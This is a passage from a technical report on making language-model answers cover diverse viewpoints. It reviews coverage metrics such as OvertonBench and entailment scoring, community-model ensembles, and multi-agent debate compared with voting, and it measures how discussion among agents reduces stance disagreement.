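The choice of entailment model can also change which system scores higher. On questions with ten listed views, the researchers' version of the ensemble scored 37.2, while Qwen2.5-3B, a small model prompted to give several perspectives, scored 24.6. When they repeated the scoring with a different entailment model, the ensemble scored 43.0 and Qwen2.5-3B scored 44.3.

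Even a correct match shows only that a value comes up somewhere in the response. The clinical explanations in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* covered the values on both sides well but scored only 0.61 out of 1 for balanced emphasis, which suggests that models spend more words on the values that support their own recommendation. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a related gap in model-written book reviews. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a range of personas, its reviews touched on 98 per cent of the topics in human reviews, but for all the models tested, coverage of whole perspectives, the combinations of opinions that reviewers express together, was considerably lower.

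Some newer tests build the list from what people have written. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single claims, groups the claims that make the same point, and checks how many groups a response covers. The paper's peer reviewers welcomed the approach but asked for evidence that a higher score matches people's own sense of pluralism. They also noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and that the method mostly treats rare and popular opinions alike. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares model outputs with individual people's responses, without using categories.

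### Asking people or models to judge

In a pairwise test, annotators read two answers to the same question and choose the one that better reflects diverse values. This test doesn't need the reference list, but it shows only which answer is better. If both answers leave out the same community, the omission doesn't affect the result. The annotators, like other readers, may not notice the omission. In *Modular Pluralism*, the five annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

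A language model can make the same choice much more cheaply. In both *Modular Pluralism* and the health study by Shetty and colleagues, GPT-4 judged the ensemble less favourably against a prompted model than human annotators did. Neither study establishes why, though GPT-4 may give more credit for length.

The judge's grading criteria also matter. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. None of these measures how many views an answer covers, so a well-written answer that presents only two views could score highly on all five.

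### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench to measure coverage by asking the people who hold each view. It has 60 questions, of which 15 are about politics and 45 about subjects such as religion, family and work. Each of the 1,208 American participants got three questions at random. For each question, the participant:

1. wrote a short answer giving their own opinion
2. read responses from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each one represented their perspective
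3. voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten answers written by other people

An algorithm then grouped participants who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as holding one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". If *W(x)* is the set of viewpoints on question *x*, the coverage of model *M*'s response is

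$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{\,y \text{ is covered by } M(x)\,\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 for a covered viewpoint and 0 otherwise. The model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the size of its group.

On gun control, participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them: people who wanted stricter laws (61 per cent of participants) and people with a mixed position (5 per cent). Its coverage was therefore 2/6 = 0.33, or 0.66 when groups are weighted by size. The other seven models covered none.

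These are the scores across all 60 questions, with a few reference points:

| | OvertonScore | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.169 | 0.524 (always the largest) |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the best model | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Covered by at least one of the eight models | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The last row is encouraging for anyone building an ensemble, because the models miss different viewpoints and together cover far more than any one of them does. This qualifies the earlier conclusion, based on the Community Alignment study, that combining ordinary assistants would add very little. But part of the gain is probably luck, because eight responses have eight chances to reach an average rating of 4. A reader would also have to read all eight responses to benefit, since merging them would lose some of the views. Even then, nearly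 a third of the viewpoints remain uncovered.

The groups can be very small. About 60 people answered each question, and they formed an average of 7.1 groups on the general questions and 9.6 on the political ones. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 2 of 13 groups and DeepSeek R1 covered 4, so DeepSeek's unweighted score was twice as high. The weighted scores were much closer, at 0.820 and 0.852. That is a difference of about two participants, so each extra "viewpoint" was probably one person. Overall, though, the grouping seems to reflect real differences. In groups of more than one person, participants approved of 85 per cent of the statements from their own group, compared with 49 per cent of those from outside it.

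Among seven of the models, those that people had rated as less politically slanted in an earlier study tended to have lower OvertonScores (a correlation of −0.41). *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) treats this as proof that pluralism differs from giving safe, centrist answers. The distinction is sound, but a correlation of that size among seven models could easily arise by chance.

Repeating the human study for every new model would be slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the political questions. They gave Gemini what each participant had written and that person's ratings of the other seven responses. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Using the average of the person's seven other ratings as the prediction, which ignores the new response, was off by 0.70.

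The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated scores, where 1 means they rank the models identically. However, that figure comes from replacing one model's human ratings at a time with automated ones and keeping the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26, largely because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68. The human scores are close together, so small errors easily change the order, and a designer shouldn't rely on such a judge to choose between two similar ensembles.

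### The original results

*Modular Pluralism* compared the ensemble with three alternatives: the main model alone, the main model with an instruction such as "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives," and the version described earlier, in which the main model picks one community model before any of them has commented.

The ensemble covered 68.5 per cent more of the listed values on average. Its gain over the strongest alternative was 27.8 per cent with Llama 2 13B as the main model and 50.3 per cent with ChatGPT. These gains are relative. According to this entailment model, the ChatGPT ensemble covered only 29.0 per cent of the listed values, so the best alternative covered about 19 per cent.

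The ensemble also did better in pairwise comparisons with ChatGPT as the main model. Its win rate was higher than that of prompting, the closest competitor, by 45.8 per cent with human annotators and 16.5 per cent with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers noticed that prompted responses often followed a rigid template of "on one hand" and "on the other", while the ensemble's read more naturally.

The system also did well on the other kinds of pluralism. It reduced the distance from survey answers in various countries by 14.9 per cent on average. On moral dilemmas, aligned models had been too certain when no answer was clearly right, and unaligned models had been too uncertain when one was. The ensemble made the aligned models less certain and the unaligned models more certain, and its overall distance from the target was 16.1 per cent lower than the best alternative's.

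### The reversal on health questions

Shetty and colleagues tested coverage on 1,649 health situations, each with about seven listed values. They reused the community models from *Modular Pluralism* and tried eight main models. The table gives the percentage of listed values covered and the average answer length with the aligned version of each main model.

| Main model | Alone | With a diversity prompt | Ensemble | Sentences with prompt | Sentences from ensemble |
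|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 | 12.7 | 9.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 | 11.6 | 5.2 |
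| Average | 26.1 | 30.5 | 20.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 |

The diversity prompt beat the ensemble with all eight models, scoring 32.2 against 18.1 with ChatGPT. The paper also states that both the prompted and unprompted models beat the ensemble in every case, aligned or unaligned, but its results include exceptions. On its own, the aligned Llama 3 8B covered 18.9 per cent of the values, compared with 24.5 per cent as part of the ensemble. With the unaligned versions of Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT, the ensemble beat both the unprompted and prompted models.

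One situation is donating a kidney when the donor has only one. The prompted answer mentioned the risk to the donor, access to healthcare, and cultural and religious beliefs that might make donation taboo. The ensemble's answer advised seeking professional medical advice and considering one's own health, which is sensible but contains hardly any disagreement.

Shetty and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because the community models, which learned from general news and social media, don't cover the range of views on health. This is probably part of the explanation, but not all of it. When they scored the six community models' comments directly, the comments together covered 47.8 per cent of the listed values, more than any answer in the table. The final answers covered 20.1 per cent on average. Six comments contain much more text than one answer, which helps their score, but the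 main model still left out many views that were in the comments it received.

Answer length is another likely cause. The prompted answers averaged 13.2 sentences and the ensemble's 8.5, and the researchers warn that their test favours answers with more sentences. They also observed that the main model sometimes put several arguments into one sentence, which can lower the entailment score. Dividing each score by the number of sentences puts the ensemble ahead with six of the eight main models. With ChatGPT, the ensemble covered 3.5 per cent of the values per sentence, compared with 2.8 per cent for the prompted answers. This calculation favours short answers, because the first few sentences usually cover the most obvious values. Still, it suggests that the ensemble's answers had relevant content despite being short.

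Shetty and colleagues also attribute the prompt's success to steady improvement in the main models, but that can't explain the result for Llama 2 13B, whose weights were the same in both studies. With this model, the ensemble in *Modular Pluralism* covered at least 27.8 per cent more of the listed values than the prompt did, while on the health questions the prompt covered more than twice as many as the ensemble. The health lists may be easier for a general model to cover, or the two studies' prompts may have differed in effectiveness.

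Using a main model specialised in the subject didn't help the ensemble. With a version of Llama 2 7B adapted to mental health, the ensemble's score fell from 15.2 to 12.0, while the prompted score rose slightly, from 23.7 to 24.9. The mental-health model may have been too narrow for general health questions. But if the biggest problem is that the main model drops comments, more medical knowledge probably wouldn't fix it.

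Human annotators compared the answers to 100 of the questions, and the ensemble had no clear advantage over any alternative. It also lagged on steerable pluralism. It did better on distributional pluralism and was sometimes the best method, although unaligned models alone generally matched the real distributions more closely.

Community models may still have something to add despite the reversal, but a designer who already has a good main model should try a one-sentence prompt first. If the ensemble loses, the designer should check the comments and the merged answer separately.

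### A single model trained for coverage

A prompt isn't the only alternative to an ensemble. Fu and colleagues trained single models to give several perspectives without being asked. They first cleaned the Value Kaleidoscope lists by removing repeated entries and adding new ones where fewer than five remained. Training then had two stages:

1. The model learned the answer format from 16,000 examples. Each answer has a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary.
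2. The model wrote a group of answers to each question. A program rewarded each answer for the share of listed perspectives it matched, for keeping its own perspectives distinct and for following the format. Training then made the answers that scored above their group's average more likely.

The matching rule in the second stage counts each listed view only once, so the model can't earn extra credit by rephrasing one popular argument. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, removing this rule lowered the score from 54.6 to 39.4 on questions with five listed views.

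For comparison, the researchers rebuilt *Modular Pluralism* with Qwen3-14B as the main model. They gave it a stronger instruction than the original, telling it to reflect diverse values and make each sentence convey a different perspective. The entailment scores below are the average probability, multiplied by 100, that the answer implies a listed view.

| System | 5 listed views | More than 10 listed views | All questions | OvertonBench questions |
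|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with a prompt | 36.6 | 24.3 | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Ensemble | 42.7 | 37.7 | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4 with a prompt | 44.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 0.428 |

The ensemble, a 14-billion-parameter model helped by six small ones, tied with GPT-5.4 on the Value Kaleidoscope questions. But GPT-5.4 was about two points ahead on questions with five to eight listed views, and the ensemble was two to three points ahead on those with nine or more. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an ensemble is most useful on questions on which people hold many different views.

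The trained model's lead on these questions is less impressive than it looks, because it was trained on examples from the same cleaned dataset as the test questions and rewarded for matching lists like those in the test. Neither GPT-5.4 nor the ensemble had such training.

The OvertonBench questions are a better check because they come from different sources. GPT-5.4 scored highest on them, the trained Qwen3-8B was close behind, and the ensemble came third. Training raised Qwen3-8B well above its prompted score, so some of what it learned carried over to new questions. With only 60 questions, the gap of 0.013 between GPT-5.4 and the trained model means little, but the ensemble's larger deficit may be real.

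These scores aren't comparable with the human scores reported earlier, because no participant rated the new answers. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted each person's ratings from their written opinion. In a pilot study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the model's predictions were off by 0.94 points on average when it was given only a written opinion, and by 0.64 points when it was also given the person's ratings of other responses.

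Fu and colleagues also changed the question put to the judge. The original question is how far a response represents a person's perspective, which they argue favours a response that takes the person's side over one that presents several sides. In their version, the judge decides whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's opinion, and gives a 4 if that perspective is prominent enough.

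The change makes sense for Overton answers. Someone who refuses vaccination on religious grounds might find her reasons stated fairly in one paragraph and still give the whole response 3 out of 5, because the other paragraphs argue against her. But the new question is easier to satisfy, since one well-placed sentence might be enough. It would be best to ask real participants both questions and report the answers separately.

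### Newer models and a fairer test

Newer models don't necessarily cover more views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used their Gemini judge to estimate how three models released in 2025 would score on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348 and GPT-5.1 0.327, slightly below the older o4-mini's 0.362. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of the eleven models compared. These figures are rough, because the same judge had overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10.

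GPT-5.4 is the most recent model in any of these comparisons, and Fu and colleagues tested it only by itself. The newest main model in an ensemble was Qwen3-14B, from 2025. A stronger main model could change the result in either direction. It would probably keep more of the community models' points when merging them, but it would also produce more of those points without their help.

Fu and colleagues also report no result for Qwen3-14B answering alone with a diversity prompt, so readers can't tell how much of the ensemble's 39.2 came from the community models. The prompted Qwen3-8B is smaller than Qwen3-14B, and GPT-5.4 is much stronger, so neither is a suitable control.

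A fairer test would use one recent main model in three ways: alone with a diversity prompt, with comments from community models, and with the same number of comments from an ordinary model. Comparing the last two would show whether the community training matters or whether any extra text helps. All three should have the same length limit, and the diversity prompt should be written as carefully as the ensemble's merging instruction.

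People who hold the different views should then rate the answers, as in OvertonBench. They could also read each answer's claims one at a time and mark those they agree with. A claim that no participant endorses would count against the answer's validity, but this would be fair only if the sample included enough members of small communities.

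## Setting up a discussion among the models

The community models in *Modular Pluralism* comment separately, so they can't answer one another's arguments. Suppose one model defends refusing a vaccine on grounds of bodily autonomy, and another argues that everyone has a duty to protect others. In a discussion, the second could object that a choice about one's own body also exposes other people to infection. The first could concede this for measles but not for tetanus, which doesn't spread from person to person, and so arrive at a narrower position that is easier to defend.

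*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) includes a real exchange between two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling. Both completely disagreed that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Terra challenged two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and revised its explanation, but kept its answer. A discussion can therefore improve the reasons a user reads even if no model changes its conclusion.

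### The steps and the choices

Most systems follow the same basic procedure:

1. **Opening answers.** Each member answers the question alone.
2. **Exchange.** Each member reads some or all of the other members' latest answers, and in some systems writes a reply.
3. **Revision.** Each member keeps its answer or changes it.
4. **Stopping.** The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until the members agree or reach a set number of rounds.
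5. **Final decision.** A vote, a judge or a moderator turns the last answers into one result.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the exchange and revision as

$$y_{i,t} = \mathcal{D}\big(x;\ \{\,y_{j,t-1} : j \in \mathcal{N}(i)\,\}\big)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y_{i,t}* is member *i*'s answer after round *t*, and *N(i)* is the set of members, including *i*, whose previous answers member *i* reads. *D* is the step in which the model reads those answers and writes a new one.

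The designer uses *N(i)* to set whose answers each model reads. Choi, Zhu and Li compared three arrangements, using five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks. After two rounds, average accuracy was 73.8 per cent when every copy read all the answers and 73.3 per cent when each read only some of them. It fell to 65.5 per cent when a central agent collected the answers and wrote the update. The drop was similar with Llama 3.1 8B. A designer can therefore have each model read fewer answers with little loss of accuracy, but should be wary of passing the whole discussion through one model.

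The order of speaking matters too. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models discuss moral dilemmas in two ways. In the synchronous version, all the models gave a verdict before reading the others' verdicts. In the round-robin version, they spoke in turn, so only the first speaker's opening verdict was independent.

It is probably safer for each model in an ensemble to give its opening answer before seeing the others', because a model tends to stick to whatever it states first. Qian found that Qwen3.8-27B had a 46 per cent probability of choosing the option it had given as its opening answer when it saw only the question, and a 93 per cent probability when it also saw that answer. A community model that spoke third might commit just as firmly to an answer it had adopted from the first two.

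One round of exchange usually seems to be enough. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested ten teams of different models on questions with known answers. Accuracy rose from 84.6 per cent before any exchange to 87.2 per cent after one round, then stayed flat.

Long discussions can also leave models without enough room to write a final answer, because the transcript grows every round. This happened to some models in this study, and the scoring program counted those cases as wrong. In one comparison, debate appeared to be 1.84 points worse than independent answers. After the researchers reran the affected debates with more room, the gap was 0.06 points.

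**When to stop.** The moral-dilemma debates ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds at most. Exchanging messages can already narrow the range of positions in a group (stance homogenization), and on a contested question, stopping at agreement would add pressure to agree. A fixed number of rounds avoids that added pressure.

**Whether to show names.** In a second paper, *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li found that models sometimes adopt a peer's view uncritically and sometimes cling to their own, though deferring is far more common. Their remedy is to remove the labels that mark which answer is the model's own and which came from a peer. An ensemble could hide the community names from its members during the discussion and restore them for the reader. Some arguments, such as an appeal to scripture, would still reveal their source.

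*Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compared rules for reaching the final decision. Voting improved results by 13.2 per cent on reasoning tasks, and requiring consensus improved them by 2.8 per cent on knowledge tasks. Neither rule suits an Overton answer, because voting discards the minority's position and consensus requires the minority to give it up. A moderator can instead report each position, the objections it faced, and the points its defender conceded. The moderator then has the same role as the main model in *Modular Pluralism* and may drop the same kinds of views.

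### Plurals

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that lets users make these choices by assembling a discussion from three kinds of parts.

*Agents* are language models with a task and, optionally, a persona, which makes them stance agents in this report's terms. A user can write the persona or have the system draw one from the ANES election survey. To draw one, the system picks a real respondent, for example a Californian under 40, and turns that person's demographic details and political positions into a prompt. Respondents who represent more of the population are more likely to be picked, so a large group of random agents resembles adult US citizens on the survey's measures. The survey doesn't cover other countries or non-citizens.

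*Structures* determine whose answers each agent reads. In a chain, each agent builds on earlier answers. In a debate, two agents reply to each other. In a graph, the user draws one-way links between agents. Giving one agent more outgoing links increases its influence, which is another way to give a minority more weight. In what the library calls an ensemble, agents answer separately, without reading one another's answers.

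*Moderators* summarise the results without taking part. Users can also give agents "combination instructions" on how to treat what they read. Some of these come from theories of deliberative democracy. One version tells agents to give more weight to rational arguments, and another tells them to value stories and testimony.

Ashkinaze and colleagues report six case studies:

| Question | Test | Result |
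|---|---|---|
| Do survey personas give more varied answers? | Full personas against prompts that gave only an ideology | More varied in 100% of comparisons with Claude Sonnet and 95% with GPT-4o |
| Do agents follow combination instructions? | 20 people tried to tell "rational" from "emotional" debates | 89% correct |
| Can simulated conservatives improve a solar company pitch? | 20 conservatives compared it with a pitch from one prompt | Preferred in 88% of trials |
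| Can simulated liberal parents improve a charter school pitch? | 20 liberal parents made a similar comparison | Preferred in 69% |
| Can simulated liberals improve a homeless shelter proposal? | 20 liberals made a similar comparison | Preferred in 66% |
| Can moderators refuse requests that conflict with a set value? | 360 decisions about environmental and physical harm | 91% correct |

The solar result shows why a detailed persona can be useful. When the researchers asked for a product that would appeal to conservatives, early versions relied on ideological appeals, such as a company founded by a veteran. Simulated individuals asked for practical features instead, including some suited to rural weather.

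However, the three preference studies provide little evidence about discussion. The ten simulated conservatives never read one another's answers. In the other two studies, three simulated liberals criticised a draft and another agent revised it, but the critics didn't debate each other. The single-prompt versions got no criticism, so some of the improvement may come from having any critic. Giving the draft to three critics without personas would show how much the personas contributed. Each study measured appeal to only one political group, so none of them tests whether an answer covers several groups' views.

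### Debating cultural norms

The strongest evidence that debate helps with cultural questions comes from *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025). They used NormAd-ETI, a set of about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, a model answers "yes", "no" or "neither" to whether a character's behaviour is socially acceptable in that country.

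The researchers formed all 21 possible pairs from seven models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Aya 23. Each model gave an opening answer, commented on its partner's answer, and answered again after reading its partner's comment. If the two still disagreed, Gemma 2 27B read the debate and chose the final answer. In a second version, each model chose whether to comment on its partner's answer or reflect on its own.

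These are the average accuracies for the version with debate alone, alongside the alternatives:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One small model | 66.9 |
| One small model after reflecting on its answer | 68.9 |
| Debate, with remaining disagreements settled at random | 71.8 |
| Debate, with remaining disagreements settled by the 27B judge | 76.3 |
| The 27B judge working alone | 79.2 |

With debate alone, the final answers were more accurate than either model working alone in 20 of the 21 pairs. When models could choose self-reflection, this was true of all 21 pairs, although average accuracy was slightly lower, at 75.6 per cent. Before the judge stepped in, both members' own answers had improved in 19 pairs with debate alone and in 14 when models could choose self-reflection.

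Ki and colleagues emphasise that small models can match a much larger one. Two pairs, Gemma 2 with Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with Aya 23, did so with debate alone, each reaching 79.7 per cent. But the larger model also judged their debates. It was prompted to rely only on the debate, but it could read the story and was good at the task. On average, about half of the improvement over a single small model disappears when a random choice replaces the judge's decision.

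The judge doesn't account for all of the improvement, though. When Gemma 2 9B debated EXAONE 3 and could choose self-reflection, 79.6 per cent of its own final answers were correct, compared with 68.9 per cent when it worked alone. That was the best individual result among many combinations, so luck probably contributed.

The task is also easier than it sounds, because every debate prompt stated the relevant social rule and told the models that it was always accurate. Without the rule, the seven single models scored between 43 and 51 per cent, while always answering "yes" would have scored 36 per cent. The results therefore show that debate helps models apply a norm they have been given. They are weaker evidence on whether debate brings out cultural knowledge that one model has and the other lacks.

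Debate also made accuracy slightly more even across cultures. Single models' average accuracy across the cultural groups was 96.0 per cent of their accuracy on stories from English-speaking countries, and debate raised this to 97.2 per cent.

Every story has a correct answer, so the study measures accuracy, not breadth of views. If both models settle on "no" for a story set in Egypt and the label is "no", the debate counts as a success, even if many Egyptians would see nothing wrong with the behaviour. An Overton answer would have to include their view. The models had no training on particular communities and no instruction to speak for one, so neither had a viewpoint to defend.

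### How much of the gain comes from voting

Taking the most common of several separate answers also improves accuracy, so a debate has to do better than a vote to show that the discussion itself helped. In the main experiments of *Debate or Vote*, a simple vote among five opening answers usually did as well as debate or better:

| Model | One answer | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
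| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

The figures are average accuracy over the seven benchmarks. Arithmetic strongly affects the Qwen result, since voting scored 99 per cent on it and the best form of debate only 76. Without arithmetic, the two methods are practically equal for Qwen, while voting still leads by about two points for Llama. Voting also needed fewer answers, because it used only the opening ones.

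The paper offers a theory of why discussion adds so little. It represents a model's belief as a number of units for each possible answer. When the model reads someone's answer, it adds one unit for that answer. Suppose five identical models each hold three units for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so each is right 60 per cent of the time. If four of the five answers are right, a model that reads them all ends up with seven units out of ten for the right answer. If only two are right, it ends up with five out of ten. Averaged over all the possible sets of answers, its belief in the right answer stays at 60 per cent:

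$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{t} \mid \text{beliefs at round } t-1\,] \;=\; p_{t-1}$$

A sequence with this property is a martingale. A vote among the five opening answers would be right 68 per cent of the time, because it fails only when most of the models are wrong.

The theory assumes that models count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so it can't prove that arguments have no effect. The experiments provide better evidence, because the models' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round. Making a model keep its answer whenever it matched the previous round's majority improved Qwen's average by about three points with two rounds of debate, but left it just short of plain voting. In an ensemble meant to show disagreement, that change would protect the majority's view, because only models in the minority could be persuaded.

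Ferreira and colleagues ran a larger test, with 23 models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They compared nine answers from three agents over three rounds with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote among nine | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
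| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |

Debate and voting were nearly equal on three tasks, and voting was better on the fourth. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens. Debate had no advantage in teams that mixed different models either. Across 80 such teams, it averaged 88.4 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent when the same models voted. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) likewise found that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

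After reading the other models' reasoning, models changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0 per cent, so the reasoning helped more often than it hurt. Still, voting over the same number of answers worked at least as well.

The drop with personas matters for stance agents. Teams of three nearly identical personas did worst, so the researchers attribute the drop to role-playing itself rather than to differences between the roles. Their personas were odd reasoning styles, such as a "Zen master communicating in koans", rather than members of communities. Even so, a designer should check the facts in a stance agent's comments separately from its opinions.

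Debate looks much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which gave teams of models puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either. On puzzles with four characters, a vote among the models' opening answers solved 17 per cent, and a vote after debate solved 69 per cent. With eight characters, the rate rose from 3 to 36 per cent.

A logic puzzle is a good subject for debate because a model can check each argument against the puzzle's statements. But the debate also took the models through the puzzle one character at a time and let them revise after each one. A single model might also have improved a lot by working this way, and the study did not include that comparison. Weak models also had trouble correcting a mistake they shared with most of the group. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began in a wrong majority, it corrected itself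 in as few as 3.6 per cent of cases, compared with 34.4 per cent for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Voting is therefore the better default for a question with one right answer, unless the members can check one another's reasoning step by step. For questions about values, a vote would only show which position is most common among the members, and the case for discussion depends on whether it produces better reasons.

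### When no answer is correct

Qian's study is closer to that case. In it, groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some groups contained only copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some combined different GPT-5.6 models, and others mixed Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. At each turn, the speaker received an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to challenge the other position, or no instruction about tone.

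The models reported strong agreement with one another's messages in 71 to 96 per cent of replies under the friendly instruction, and in 10 to 19 per cent under the hostile one. Their answers to the survey questions hardly changed. In the two-member debates, models switched options in only 4 to 5 per cent of turns. In their last turn of a debate, they still chose their original option in 92 to 97 per cent of cases.

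Qian also secretly instructed some models to oppose whatever their partner had just argued. The partners pushed back, but only 7.7 per cent of them changed their answer, compared with 6.4 per cent in the ordinary debates. The system should therefore record each member's answer before and after the discussion, because a designer can't tell from how heated it looks whether anyone changed position.

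Models that switched answers mostly did so after conceding a point. In one case, a model changed its answer because its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which it had missed. Qian argues that such exchanges are rare because all the models start from the same prompt and much the same knowledge, and recommends giving them different information. The models had no personas or community training, and they strongly agreed with most messages even without an instruction about tone.

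Community models might do better, since each has learned from text that the others haven't seen. A model trained on a religious forum could give a reason for refusing a vaccine that no other model had raised, and the others could then respond to it. Qian didn't test this, and it would help only if the forum's members actually give that reason.

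## Measuring how discussion erases disagreement

In Qian's debates, models rarely changed their answers to opinion questions, no matter how hostile the exchange was. But in other experiments, groups of stance agents that began evenly split have often ended with every member on one side. Before letting an ensemble's members talk to one another, a designer needs to know how much disagreement the group will lose and how much of that loss the discussion causes.

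### Two measures of disagreement

Suppose each agent has a position between −1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly for). *Stance variance* is the average squared distance of the agents' positions from the group's mean:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x_i^t - \bar{x}^t\big)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of agents, *x_i^t* is agent *i*'s position after round *t*, and *x̄^t* is the mean position. The variance is 0 when all agents agree and 1 when half of them are at each extreme.

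In a hypothetical example, five agents start at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Their mean is 0 and their squared distances from it are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, so the variance is 0.5. After several rounds of discussion, the variance falls to 0.10, a drop of 0.40. Suppose it would have fallen to 0.28 if each agent had reread only its own earlier messages. Then 0.22 of the drop would have happened without any contact, and interaction accounts for only the remaining 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18.

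*Stance entropy* suits answers that fall into categories, such as yes and no. If *p(θ)* is the share of agents with stance *θ*, then

$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log_2 p(\theta)$$

Four agents split two against two have an entropy of 1 bit. A three-to-one split has 0.81 bits, and a unanimous group has 0.

Entropy doesn't measure how strongly agents hold their positions. Two agents at −0.1 and two at 0.1 have the same entropy as two at −1 and two at 1, although the variance is 0.01 in the first group and 1 in the second. Variance falls to 0 whether the agents all converge on neutral or all move to the same extreme, so a designer also needs their average distance from neutral to tell these outcomes apart.

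### The same agents in a group and alone

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with solo runs. Each run had 25 stance agents, all using the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-7B. A prompt gave each agent a job, such as nurse or factory worker, and a starting position on abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether the country should move to the left. Twelve agents started on each side and one started neutral. The prompt also told 13 of them that, like humans, they had confirmation bias.

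The agents stated their assigned positions in the first round. In each of the next nine rounds, an agent read its own last message and those of its neighbours in a network, then gave its current view in two or three sentences. It never saw the other agents' jobs or position labels. Another model, Gemma 2 9B, placed each message on a seven-point scale. On a sample of 1,473 messages, its label matched a human annotator's exactly in 62 per cent and was within one step in 93 per cent.

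In the solo runs, the agents started from the same first-round messages as in the group runs but afterwards saw only their own. The average variance after the first round was therefore 0.573 in every condition, and any difference between a group and its solo run arose later. Three models, four subjects and three random set-ups produced 36 solo runs. The researchers compared each with group runs on three networks, for 108 comparisons.

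| Condition | Other agents each one reads | Variance after ten rounds | Average loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0 | 0.324 | 44 |
| Small-world network (mostly near neighbours, with a few long-distance links) | about 6 | 0.165 | 70 |
| Two blocks with few links between them | 6 to 7 | 0.097 | 82 |
| Everyone reads everyone | 24 | 0.075 | 86 |

The group ended with less variance than its solo run in 98 of the 108 comparisons. Four of the ten exceptions were close to ties. The count was also 98 when the researchers used the positions the agents themselves declared, so the result doesn't depend on Gemma's readings.

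Averaged over the three networks, the groups' variance fell by 0.46. The solo runs account for 0.25 of that and interaction for 0.21, so more than half of the loss would have happened without any discussion. Without the solo runs, all of it would have looked like an effect of discussion.

Almost all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. The prompts may have caused some of it, because only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position. In the groups, 62 to 69 per cent of the total fall in variance had also happened by the second round.

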